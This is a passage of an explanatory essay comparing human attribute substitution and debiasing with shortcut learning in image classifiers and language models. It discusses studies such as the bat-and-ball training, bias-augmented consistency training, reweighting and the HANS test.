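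The contrast between answering and learning is less sharp than the table suggests. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) argues that people rarely work out on the spot which heuristic to use, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved that problem for most decisions. If this is right, the respondents in the Tom W. study had acquired the habit of judging by resemblance long before, and the question only triggered it, much as a prompt triggers a habit that a language model learned in training.

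People also learn shortcuts the way classifiers do. Bob's rote learning happened before the exam, and an essay question would have exposed it. So although attribute substitution and shortcut learning differ in timing, a person can do either, and a language model probably can too.

### Correction

Both people and networks leave many errors uncorrected. A classifier computes its output once and stops, so it has no process that could correct an error while it produces an answer. People do have such a process, as shown by the drop in the number of problems they solve when they also have to remember dots. But they often fail to notice the error, and sometimes they use the process to defend it. Even when the errors look alike, they need different remedies in people and in classifiers.

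People sometimes spend too long on a decision. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, in which people gathered more information than would have earned them the most in the time available. A general unwillingness to spend time therefore doesn't explain why people fail to check "ten cents". The reason probably has more to do with the lack of any sign that the answer needs checking.

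Reasoning models can review their intermediate steps, so they have a chance to correct themselves that a classifier lacks. The results on altered puzzles and nested sentences show that this often helps. But some of the reasoning models reasoned their way to the familiar answer, which is closer to what people did when they argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100.

### Making the best of limited resources

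Even if the premises don't all hold as stated, a more general theory might explain both phenomena. Lieder and Griffiths propose that psychologists explain heuristics as the best use of a limited mind, an approach they call resource-rational analysis. The best heuristic is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)],

where E stands for an average over what might happen and u is the value of the resulting judgement. The cost depends on the time t that the heuristic takes, the mental resources ρ that it occupies, and the value λ of those resources for other purposes.

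For example, someone betting on one of two outcomes could imagine how things might turn out and choose whichever outcome comes up more often. If the likelier outcome has a probability of 0.7 and comes up in imagination at the same rate, a person who imagines one case will bet correctly with a probability of

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Imagining three cases raises this to 0.61, and no number of cases can raise it above 0.7. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) cites an analysis by Vul and colleagues which concludes that one case may be enough if the stakes are low. As each case takes more time or effort to imagine, the best strategy changes from always choosing the likelier option to choosing each option about as often as it is correct. People often do the latter, which looks irrational if thinking is assumed to take no time or effort.

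This approach explains why a sensible person might judge by resemblance. It is harder to apply to an ordinary classifier, because the standard training loss measures only errors, not effort. In the simplicity-bias experiment, the networks were less accurate because they relied on the simple feature, although they had the capacity to learn the complex ones. Even if gradient descent indirectly penalizes complexity, it is hard to see what benefit offset the lost accuracy, unless a shorter rule is valuable for its own sake.

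The approach is also very flexible, because when its predictions fail, its last step is to revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and try again. Lieder and Griffiths openly call it a methodological device rather than a finished theory, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) treats many heuristics as approximate Bayesian computation, a statistical method that simulates cases and compares them with the observed data, and disputes the idea that heuristics sacrifice accuracy to save effort. Someone judging Dick, the man whose sketch fits engineers and lawyers equally well, might imagine 70 engineers and 30 lawyers and keep the ones who resemble him. If a tenth of each group do, 7 engineers and 3 lawyers remain, which gives the correct probability of 0.7 that he is an engineer. A person would have to imagine equal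 numbers of engineers and lawyers to reach the subjects' answer of 0.5. On this account, judging resemblance is a legitimate step towards judging probability, and the error comes from imagining the wrong mixture of people. A cow classifier does not simulate cases, so it has no obvious equivalent of this process.

### Networks that acquire human biases

More direct evidence comes from networks that develop human biases without training on human answers. Researchers build them by meta-learning, which trains a network on many related problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

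In their review, Binz and colleagues illustrate the method with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of

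(10/9 + 43/4) ÷ (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm,

which is a little below the insects' average of 14.3 cm, because most species are smaller. A network that has practised on many imaginary species gives predictions very close to these. It doesn't apply Bayes' rule at the time, because the work went into its training.

This suggests that biases might appear if the network is too small to learn the full solution. In a 2020 study that the review describes, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on probability problems and varied the number of hidden units, the elements between input and output. The network with just one hidden unit showed several human biases, including conservatism (changing one's mind too little in response to evidence) and neglect of base rates.

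These two biases seem to contradict each other. If

log(final odds) = a × log(base-rate odds) + b × log L,

where L measures the strength of the evidence as before, then Bayes' rule requires a and b both to equal 1. A person who neglects base rates has an a that is too low, while a conservative person has a b that is too low. Binz and colleagues note that the small networks developed different biases in different contexts, depending on the problems they had trained on. One would expect a network with little capacity to rely on whatever was most informative in its training and neglect the rest. If people are similar, someone used to problems with uninformative base rates should neglect them even where they matter.

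Of the theories, this one comes closest to a single mechanism for people and models, because the network's bias is a kind of shortcut that works on the problems the network is usually given and fails on others. Still, a network can reproduce a human bias without sharing its cause. As Lieder and Griffiths point out, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. A better test would change the problems that people practise on and see whether their biases change as the network's do.

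Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, made predictions about people and tested them. Their networks learned to choose the better of two options, each with four attributes, such as two films with different ratings and awards. They trained the networks to minimise

prediction error + β × description length,

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network, and β sets how much each bit counts. The penalty therefore applies to storing the procedure, unlike in the study by Dasgupta and colleagues, which limited the memory available for running it.

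The networks' strategies depended on what they knew in advance about the attributes.

| What the network knows in advance | Strategy it learns |
|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most | Go by the most important attribute and ignore the rest |
| Whether each attribute is good or bad | Add up all the attributes with equal weight |
| Neither | Give each attribute its own weight |

The researchers then gave 28 students the same kind of problem, presented as a sports contest between aliens. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten choices, with different weights in each task, and learned after every choice which alien had won. The attributes appeared in order of importance. As predicted, a rule that used only the top attribute best described the choices of 23 students. This comparison left out the networks with the penalty, which make nearly the same predictions as the rule. The students chose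 correctly 68 percent of the time, while the best possible learner would have reached 85 percent by the tenth choice. Two further experiments supported the other predictions.

Nobody had hurried the students or hidden any information from them, so ordinary limits on time and memory don't obviously explain why they ignored three of the four attributes. The equal-weight strategy of adding up all four numbers takes more work than looking at one, but it is short to describe because it needs only one weight. This suggests that people sometimes prefer rules that take little memory to store over rules that take little computation to run. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a student who doesn't know which attribute matters most can't rely on that attribute alone.

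The study gives some support to the idea that people and networks respond to the same kind of ease, but the researchers had to add a penalty to the networks' training. Networks trained without it favoured the simple strategies at first, then often used several attributes. Ordinary image classifiers take shortcuts without such a penalty, so this theory may explain people better than it explains classifiers. The students also knew which attribute was most important and may have relied on it deliberately, whereas people don't notice when they engage in attribute substitution.

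### Measures that become goals

Organisations also pursue stand-ins. When a school's reputation depends on test scores, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores become a poorer guide to how well the school educates its pupils. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure and regard it as an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals. In the abstract, they list economics, academia, machine learning and ecology among the fields where people have described it, and ask whether the resemblance is superficial or comes from one mechanism. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), the team concludes that the cases share a principle, namely that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal it is supposed to measure.

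A simple model shows part of the problem. Let the measured score be M = G + E, where G is the real goal and E is everything else that affects the score. If G and E are independent and normally distributed, candidates who score m above average will on average be better on the real goal by only

m × var(G)/(var(G) + var(E)).

If G and E vary equally, half of an outstanding score has nothing to do with the goal, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the measure. Once people have a reason to raise E, for example by drilling pupils on test questions, the score becomes even less informative.

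Proxy failure describes how designers use test accuracy better than it describes how a network uses grass to identify cows. Designers want a classifier that recognises cows, but they select for accuracy on an in-distribution test, and training produces a classifier that scores well without that ability. Proxy failure also describes how developers use raters' approval to tune a chatbot. It doesn't fit the Tom W. study, where nobody was selecting for resemblance and the judgements did nothing to weaken the link between resemblance and probability.

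Surrogation, in which managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal itself, is a better match for attribute substitution. A manager who believes that a higher satisfaction score is the same thing as better service has replaced one attribute with another, but one who knows the difference and pursues the score for the bonus hasn't. To tell them apart, one could remove the bonus and see who still pursues the score.

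Proxy failure also has limits that don't apply to individual judgements. According to the theory, the pressure need not make a measure useless, because competition drives out firms whose internal measures lead them to make unusable products, and managers know that their jobs depend on keeping the problem in check. Someone who misjudges Tom W. doesn't risk losing a business or a job.

### The same sentences for people and BERT

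Theories that cover both people and networks would be more convincing if the two made the same errors on the same material. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) compared how 304 English speakers and several versions of BERT, an early language model, understood the same sentences. Half the sentences were plausible and half were implausible, such as "The ball kicked the boy." People read a sentence and, after it disappeared, answered a question such as "Did the boy kick the ball?" BERT received the sentence and a matching statement together and judged whether one followed from the other. To make the task harder, the researchers sometimes joined the sentence to one or two others.

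| | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Two statements | 86.2% | 68.3% |
| Three statements | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| All items | 86.6% | 69.2% |

(The human figures count the majority answer of three people for each item.)

People and models both did worse with more statements, and both were almost always right when the correct answer was "yes". When it was "no", people's accuracy fell to 76.5 percent. Asami and Sugawara think people often recognised the words without working out who had done what to whom. Plausibility made little difference to people's accuracy (87.9 against 85.4 percent), so they don't seem to have been answering a question about what usually happens.

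However, people and BERT differed in where they made errors. One type of item used sentences with three nouns, such as "The boy gave the girl to the apple", and asked whether the boy had given the apple to the girl. When the correct answer was "no", people got 66.0 percent of these items right and BERT 7.0 percent. For passive sentences such as "The boy was kicked by the ball", people got 85.6 percent right and BERT 43.5 percent.

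BERT's answers matched people's on 74.3 percent of all items, which is about what one would expect by chance. Given the accuracies reported for each type of sentence, people and BERT would agree on about 73 percent of items even if their errors were otherwise unrelated. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that, among sentences of the same type, those that misled people were especially likely to mislead BERT.

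The causes also seem to differ. People had to remember the sentence, and their accuracy on the "no" items fell from 86.9 to 67.3 percent as the number of statements rose from one to three. BERT received everything at once, so it had nothing to remember. Retraining it with 800 examples of the difficult constructions raised its agreement with people to 84.3 percent, so much of the original difference came from gaps in its training. BERT is a small and old model, and current ones would probably make far fewer of these errors. The experiment is still a useful warning that people and a model can respond to difficulty similarly for different reasons.

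### The level at which the two are alike

Whether two systems share a mechanism depends on how abstractly we describe them. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which Griffiths and colleagues describe as the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Brains and computer chips differ as hardware. A claim about a shared mechanism is most naturally about algorithms, and most of the evidence is against a shared algorithm. When asked a question, people compare a personality sketch with a stereotype, and they can often use another method if they get a hint. A classifier applies a fixed function that gradient descent found during training. When researchers have given people and networks the same pictures or sentences, the two have often relied on different cues or failed on different items.

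Attribute substitution and shortcut learning look more alike if we describe only the problem, which is having to rely on imperfect cues. But that description is too general to be very informative, since it fits rats, students and schools as well as classifiers. Even then the problems differ somewhat, because a person has to answer the question, while a classifier has to do whatever its labels specify.

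Griffiths and colleagues propose further levels between the problem and the algorithm, each of which specifies a system's basic operations and what resources each one uses. The strongest case for a common explanation is at these levels. A learner with limited capacity adapts to the problems it usually meets, then applies what it has learned to a problem where the usual relation between cue and target no longer holds. This fits the Tom W. respondents, since people who resemble a group often do belong to it. It also fits the cow classifier and the language model that gives the old answer to an altered version of a famous puzzle, and it explains why psychologists and machine-learning researchers both look for errors in cases where the cue and the target diverge.

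But this explanation doesn't predict which cue a learner will use, because that depends on which cues are easiest for it, and those differ between people and models. A psychologist who knew every human heuristic would have had no reason to expect image classifiers to rely on texture.

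## Debiasing in people and its counterparts for models

Kahneman and Frederick propose that people substitute a related attribute for the target attribute when the target is hard to judge, the related attribute comes to mind easily, and they fail to correct the result. Each condition suggests a remedy. Someone who judges the distance of mountains by how blurred they look could use a map, which makes distance easier to judge. A camera filter that cuts through haze would remove the misleading blur. A companion could remind the person that the day is hazy, which people know but rarely take into account. Models rely on different cues from people, but the same three kinds of remedy exist for both, and which remedy works is evidence of what went wrong.

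### Making the target easier to judge

The best-studied remedy of this kind replaces probabilities with counts, called natural frequencies. Suppose again that 1 percent of cases are positive, and that a test detects 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the rest. In counts, 10 of 1,000 cases are positive, and the test flags 9 of them along with 99 of the other 990. The probability that a flagged case is positive is

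9/(9 + 99) ≈ 8.3 percent.

When a problem gives counts instead of probabilities, the counts already contain the base rate, so people don't have to multiply by it. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24 percent of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with counts and 4 percent with probabilities. They then studied why most people still fail with counts, and found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students problems in both formats and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

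Training can get people into the habit of using counts, which are easier to reason with than probabilities. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students solved 68 percent of problems stated in counts and 36 percent of those stated in probabilities. One hour of training raised the success rate on the probability problems to 64 percent. Of 577 students, 173 improved and 8 got worse.

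How long training in Bayesian reasoning helps depends on what people learn. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which some people practised inserting numbers into Bayes' rule and others practised drawing grids or trees of counts. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards the rule group solved about 60 percent and the counts group 75 to 90 percent, including problems of a new kind. Five weeks later the rule group had fallen to around 20 percent, while the counts group had kept its gains. When the researchers offered a reward for later success, people who had learned the rule still solved about 70 percent, apparently because some had revised.

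These problems require a calculation that many people can't do, so a better format could help even if nobody had been substituting. The Linda problem is more informative because its rule is simple. Asking for counts did not remove the error in the large replication, but Franca Agnoli and David Krantz found in 1989 that brief training in the logic of sets improved performance on a simple version. Perhaps people need to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, and they can miss this when they are only asked for counts.

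### Explaining the bat-and-ball error

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave people a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem without algebra. They told participants that the ball costs 5 cents, that many people answer 10 cents, and that a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20. Participants solved new versions of the problem before and after this training by the two-response method, with eight seconds for the quick answer. The table shows the second of the three main studies, in which the trained group received three explanations.

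| | Quick answers correct before | Change | Considered answers correct before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 8.3% | +45.7 points | 15.3% | +47.2 points |
| Without explanations | 5.2% | +6.1 points | 6.4% | +5.7 points |

Quick and considered answers improved about equally after the explanations, so the right method itself seems to have become easier to bring to mind. If the explanations had only taught people to check their first answer, the considered answers should have improved much more than the quick ones. Boissin and colleagues also point out that nobody learns algebra from scratch in five minutes, so most participants must already have known what they needed and failed to apply it.

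To test whether people had merely learned to halve the tempting answer, the researchers wrote a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer for one ball is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30, but the correct answer is 15. Correct considered answers rose by 27.3 points in the trained group and 7.7 in the other. People who had benefited from the training halved less often than before, while those who hadn't tended to halve more.

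Two months later, 34 of the 47 trained participants took another test and solved 51.5 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent before training and 66 percent just after it. But the training did not help with other puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (second, not first), or how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if four carpenters make four chairs in four hours (also four hours). A general habit of checking should have helped with these too, so people had probably learned a method for one type of problem.

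People may be more attached to an answer that comes from a stereotype than to the bat-and-ball error, which comes from subtraction. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested training on base rates and conjunctions. In one problem, person K is drawn at random from 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and K is brave. "Businessman" is the better answer unless a fireman is more than 249 times as likely to be brave as a businessman. After a short explanation, most people answered such problems correctly at once, and the effect lasted at least two months. The advantage over untrained people may be smaller on these problems, though. On the last base-rate problem, 40 of the 50 trained people and 32 of the 51 untrained people answered correctly. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues) repeated the training with 147 French speakers on all three types of problem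 and found the effect again.

For an image classifier, the equivalent is to make the intended feature easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues did this by enlarging the bird in their composite pictures, and the networks relied on it more. Extended reasoning can bring a language model closer to a hard target by letting it calculate in steps. In the 2026 tests by Avena and colleagues, it improved models' performance on counterintuitive probability problems. But a model can also use those steps to check an answer it has already reached, so an improvement doesn't show whether the calculation or the checking helped.

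### Making the stand-in less tempting

People form impressions of similarity and liking automatically, so it is easier to change the question than to stop the impression. If a group contains 4 boys and 996 girls and person T is "young", the description favours neither answer, and people with time to think have little trouble. This avoids substitution without teaching anyone to resist it. It also doesn't always work, since the uninformative sketch of Dick was enough to make people ignore the proportions of engineers and lawyers. (Later research found that people neglect explicitly stated proportions less reliably than the original experiment suggested.)

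Another approach, considering the opposite, has people look for reasons why their first idea might be wrong. The first idea stays as accessible as before, but competing ideas also come to mind. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reviews two studies from 1998 in which people wrote five to ten sentences about what they could do instead of a proposed option. This made them less likely to choose that option, with effects of 0.49 and 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is an improvement only if the option was a poor one.

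With a language model, an experimenter can remove the misleading material. Malek and colleagues did something similar in 2025 when they moved altered puzzles to a new setting, and all nine models they tested did better. But this requires knowing what is misleading. A developer could instead have the model restate each question before answering. This might not help a model that reads "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as a mistake, because it would probably "correct" the phrase when restating the question.

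Bias-augmented consistency training builds the same idea into the model. Researchers take a question with and without a misleading feature, such as a hint at a wrong answer, and train the model to reason the same way in both cases. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, training GPT-3.5-Turbo against one such bias reduced biased reasoning by 86 percent on new tasks. For biases not included in the training, the average reduction was 37 percent. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it can't correct an error that the model also makes without the misleading feature. Some questions also have no version without that feature. In the Linda problem, for example, the misleading description is also the evidence. The results show that such training can generalise, but GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so they don't show how much a current model would gain.

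### Retraining and reweighting

Designers can also retrain a network on data in which the shortcut fails. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at their two hospitals, identifying the hospital no longer helped, and the networks seemed to do better in Indiana. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data, the reward model's bias toward length disappeared in one collection of ratings but hardly changed in another.

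If designers can't collect new data, they can give rare examples more weight. In the invented set of 500 cows and 500 camels, 980 photographs had the usual background and 20 had the other one. A rule that goes by background is wrong on those 20, an error of 2 percent. If each of them counts 49 times, they carry as much weight as the other 980 together, and the weighted error of the background rule becomes

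(20 × 49)/(980 + 20 × 49) = 50 percent.

If the shape rule misclassifies one animal in fifty on every background, its weighted error is still 2 percent. Training now strongly favors the shape rule.

The cost is that 20 photographs determine half the result. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here it is

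1,960²/(980 + 20 × 49²) ≈ 78,

so the 1,000 photographs are now worth about 78. A single mislabelled cow on sand does as much damage as 49 mislabelled cows on grass. Designers also have to know which photographs are the rare ones, which usually means that they already suspect the shortcut.

Reweighting may achieve little in a network that can memorise its training data. Once the network classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero whatever the weights. The formula from Lim and colleagues also suggests that the benefit depends on the data. With a variance of 0.1 within clusters, a cluster with 95 percent of the examples ended up with a weight of 0.90 and one with 5 percent got 0.33. If reweighting gives each cluster half the total and leaves the variance unchanged, both get

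0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

With a variance of 0.001, the original weights were already almost equal, so there was little to correct.

Suppressing a shortcut doesn't ensure that the intended feature replaces it. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in 2026, their model wrote shorter answers but became more confident and less accurate. Something similar could happen to a person who learns to ignore stereotypes without learning to use base rates.

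### Strengthening monitoring

Some interventions only try to make people use what they already know. In 1984, Henry Zukier and Albert Pepitone found that people used base rates more when told to think as statisticians, though the instruction added no information about the problem. Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and their colleagues found that subject matter had a similar effect. Given problems with the same formal structure, people reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and rarely about individual people. Mentioning that someone had drawn a sample also helped. But even when people notice a factor they have neglected, they tend to adjust their first impression too little.

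The popular advice to slow down has weaker support. Most earlier experiments compared slow thinking with hurried thinking, so they couldn't show whether slowing down helped or hurrying hurt. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, added a group that worked at its own pace. Their 1,706 participants solved problems involving six biases, including base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. Hurrying clearly reduced accuracy. Slowing down helped slightly at most, and the evidence for that benefit was equivocal. Paying participants for accuracy also helped slightly.

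Lawson and colleagues also tested whether participants knew the relevant rules, using simple questions without a tempting stereotype, such as whether a staircase is more likely to have five steps or to have five steps and a carpet. Knowledge of the rules helped to explain who solved the harder problems, even after accounting for differences in reflectiveness. That makes sense, because someone who doesn't know the conjunction rule may only become more confident with further thought that Linda is a feminist bank teller.

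Repetition without feedback helps even less. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Thirty-eight gave mostly wrong answers throughout, although nearly everyone kept solving the control items, so boredom doesn't explain their errors. Fourteen were right from the start. Only ten learned to solve the problem during the experiment, always within the first 20 problems. Most of them needed to correct themselves only once, and after that their quick answers were right too.

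A rough equivalent for language models is to sample several answers to the same question and take the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and a tempting wrong one 60 percent, and the samples are independent, a majority of five will be right only about 32 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer can correct random errors, but it makes a consistent error more frequent. Jhang (2026) similarly concludes that eliciting several estimates does not uniformly debias a model's judgements.

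Extended reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check its work, but the results depend on how the model uses it. In the 2025 puzzle studies, reasoning models usually did better than ordinary ones, but not always. Prompts that warn of the error, such as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' instruction not to use memorised solutions, have had modest effects. Such a warning is more like telling people that the bat-and-ball problem is tricky than like explaining the solution. Telling people it was tricky helped some of them, but most still got the wrong answer.

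### One session of training and its field test

Longer training programmes usually combine several remedies. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (*Debiasing Decisions*, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both defined several biases and suggested ways to avoid them, such as considering alternative explanations and base rates. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour or investigated a crime, made decisions designed to elicit each bias, then received feedback and practice. One version gave extra practice questions to players who answered in a biased way, much as reweighting gives extra weight to the examples on which a shortcut fails.

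For errors due to representativeness, the game had an immediate effect of 1.51 standard deviations and the video 1.80. Twelve weeks later, the effects were 1.05 and 1.09. These are very large for a single session, but everyone received either the game or the video, so the experiments could not measure how much people would have improved just by taking the tests again.

An earlier experiment in the same paper covered other biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising and distinguishing the biases, against 59 for those who played the game. But the game reduced biased answers by 46 percent, and the video by only 19 percent. Evidently people can learn to recognise a bias and still fall for it, which may be why warnings achieve so little.

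Players improved as much on three forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered as on the three it taught (0.79 and 0.78 standard deviations, respectively). Boissin and colleagues found no such transfer between puzzles. The difference may be that "look for evidence against your idea" applies to many problems, unlike the solution to the bat-and-ball problem.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game helps when nobody mentions bias. Business students played it either before or after a course case exercise, without knowing the two were connected. The case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, asked whether a racing team should race or withdraw. The potential winnings favoured racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly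 fail in the cold. Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't. The accepted manuscript reports this as a 29 percent reduction, but the abstract of the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19 percent, which matches the raw figures (13.4/72.2 ≈ 0.19).

The students chose their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. To check this, the researchers compared only the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after. The difference was larger in this group, 48.0 percent against 72.7 percent. The effect was also about as strong six weeks after training as in the first eleven days.

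In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the same racing case in a 40-minute session for 71 analysts and 118 students. The analysts made up over half of those who assess national risks in one European country. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, though neither was compared with an untrained group. The analysts were less biased than the students before the training, even on questions outside their field. Confirmation bias is different from attribute substitution, so these studies show what training can do in general but provide little evidence about substitution.

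### When training only makes people cautious

In the racing case, withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one. Training that only made students more hesitant would have produced the same result, and trained students were indeed less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues also analysed the students' written reasons, which suggested that trained students had looked less for confirming evidence. This is evidence that caution doesn't fully explain the result. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have tested this more directly.

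Bishop and colleagues included such a test in their study of a semester-long critical thinking course. The course taught simple rules, such as not inferring causes from correlations alone, and had students practise them on increasingly difficult cases. At the start and end of the semester, 113 students on the course and 284 in other philosophy classes rated how strongly the facts in each argument supported its conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). For example, they rated the argument that a new law must have reduced crime because crime fell by 3 percent afterwards. The researchers also included two sound arguments, to see whether the course just made students sceptical of everything.

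| Argument | Course students, before and after | Other students, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound, about a cause | 4.34, 2.73 | 4.54, 4.65 |
| Sound, about a cause | 4.21, 3.97 | 4.15, 4.24 |
| Unsound, about a choice | 5.38, 2.24 | 5.38, 5.65 |
| Sound, about a choice | 6.10, 5.88 | 6.17, 6.12 |

Relative to the other students, the course students' ratings fell by 1.72 points for the unsound causal argument and 0.33 for the sound one. For the arguments about a choice, the falls were 3.41 and 0.17. General scepticism would therefore account for about a fifth of the fall for the unsound causal argument and a twentieth of the fall for the unsound argument about a choice. Sixteen months later the course students still did better on four of the five rules, with effects of 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations, though only 28 of them took that test. The students had also chosen their own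 courses.

A warning to a language model needs the same check. Suppose a model gives the tempting answer on 98 percent of control items, where that answer is right, and on 60 percent of conflict items, where it is wrong. A warning then makes the model abandon that answer a quarter of the time on both, so the rates fall to 73.5 and 45 percent. If the model always switches to the right answer on conflict items, its accuracy there rises from 40 to 55 percent. But its accuracy on control items falls from 98 to 73.5 percent, and its average accuracy across the two drops from 69 to about 64 percent. Testing only conflict items would therefore make the warning look successful. The gap between the two rates at which the model gives the tempting answer also shrinks, from 38 points to 28.5, whereas a warning that helped the model recognise misleading questions would widen it.

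When Fascendini and colleagues removed the tricks from riddles in 2026, nine tenths of the models' errors came from treating the riddles as if they still contained tricks. Warning such a model about trick questions could easily make it do worse. Training can also overcorrect, as it seems to have done in the newer reward models that reject correct answers for being wordy.

### Using remedies to find the cause

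If substitution needs all three conditions, removing any one of them should stop it, but that doesn't guarantee a right answer. A person who has been warned that "ten cents" is wrong and can't work out the solution may just guess, so the warning would stop the substitution without improving accuracy. A researcher therefore has to count tempting answers as well as right ones.

The most informative result is one in which a single type of remedy helps and the others don't.

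| What helps | Likely failure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the rule or simplifying the format, but not a warning | The target was hard to judge | The person or model never knew the rule |
| Removing the tempting cue, with the rest of the problem unchanged | The stand-in was too accessible | The new version is easier to understand |
| A general warning, with no information about the rule | Monitoring | Answers became more cautious overall |
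| None of these | Probably inability or a misunderstanding of the task | The remedies were too weak |

By this reasoning, most errors on the bat-and-ball problem occur because people have difficulty bringing the right method to mind. Warnings and repetition change few people's answers, but a short explanation changes most of them, even under time pressure. The explanation also includes the information that 10 cents is wrong, so its effect could partly come from that. But people who received only that information often kept the answer, so the rest of the explanation must account for much of the effect. Monitoring can also improve even when answers do not. In the study with three explanations, trained participants who still gave wrong quick answers had become much less confident in them than in their answers to control items.

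GPT-4o recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles when the same logic appeared in a new setting. This suggests that the model could do most of the reasoning, but the familiar wording led it to substitute the original puzzle for the altered one. A warning had a smaller effect in the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, but they used different puzzles and models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A proper test would use the same items to compare rewording the problem, stating the relevant rule and giving a general warning, with control items for each.

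If a prompt or a change in the input makes a model succeed, the model already had the ability, but if it succeeds only after retraining, it may have acquired the ability during retraining. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks without the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly. This shows that the simple feature had kept the original networks from learning the complex features, but it doesn't mean that those networks had learned them and failed to use them.

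## Detecting substitution by comparing answers

Two designs from research on people can reveal a substituted task from a system's answers alone. Researchers can pair a conflict item with a control item, or they can ask the suspected easier question separately, as in the Tom W. study. They can therefore use both designs on a commercial model whose internal workings they can't inspect.

### Sentence pairs and word matching

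*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced an early paired test for language models. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right by checking only that the main words of the second sentence appear in the first. But the same check gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

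On MNLI, the standard training data for this task, word matching gives the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 examples it applies to, or about 89 percent. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. Word matching, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer on only half of them. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on that half. On the other half they mostly scored below 10 percent, where guessing would score 50. BERT scored 0 percent on simple swaps, such as whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor."

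Online workers found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76 percent accuracy, but they did about equally well on both halves (75 and 77 percent), so their errors probably didn't come from matching words. BERT's errors probably didn't come from an inability to distinguish subjects from objects, since the same version of BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require this.

A test needs both halves because a model could get a perfect score on the second by always answering "doesn't follow". McCoy and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained the models on extra examples that contradicted word matching. The models mostly did very well afterwards. But in one experiment, the researchers included passive sentences that don't imply the second sentence but left out those that do. BERT then got 0 percent on the kind they had left out, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, which was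 to answer "doesn't follow" for every passive sentence.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. The other models seem to have answered an easier question, whether 50 metres is short enough to walk.

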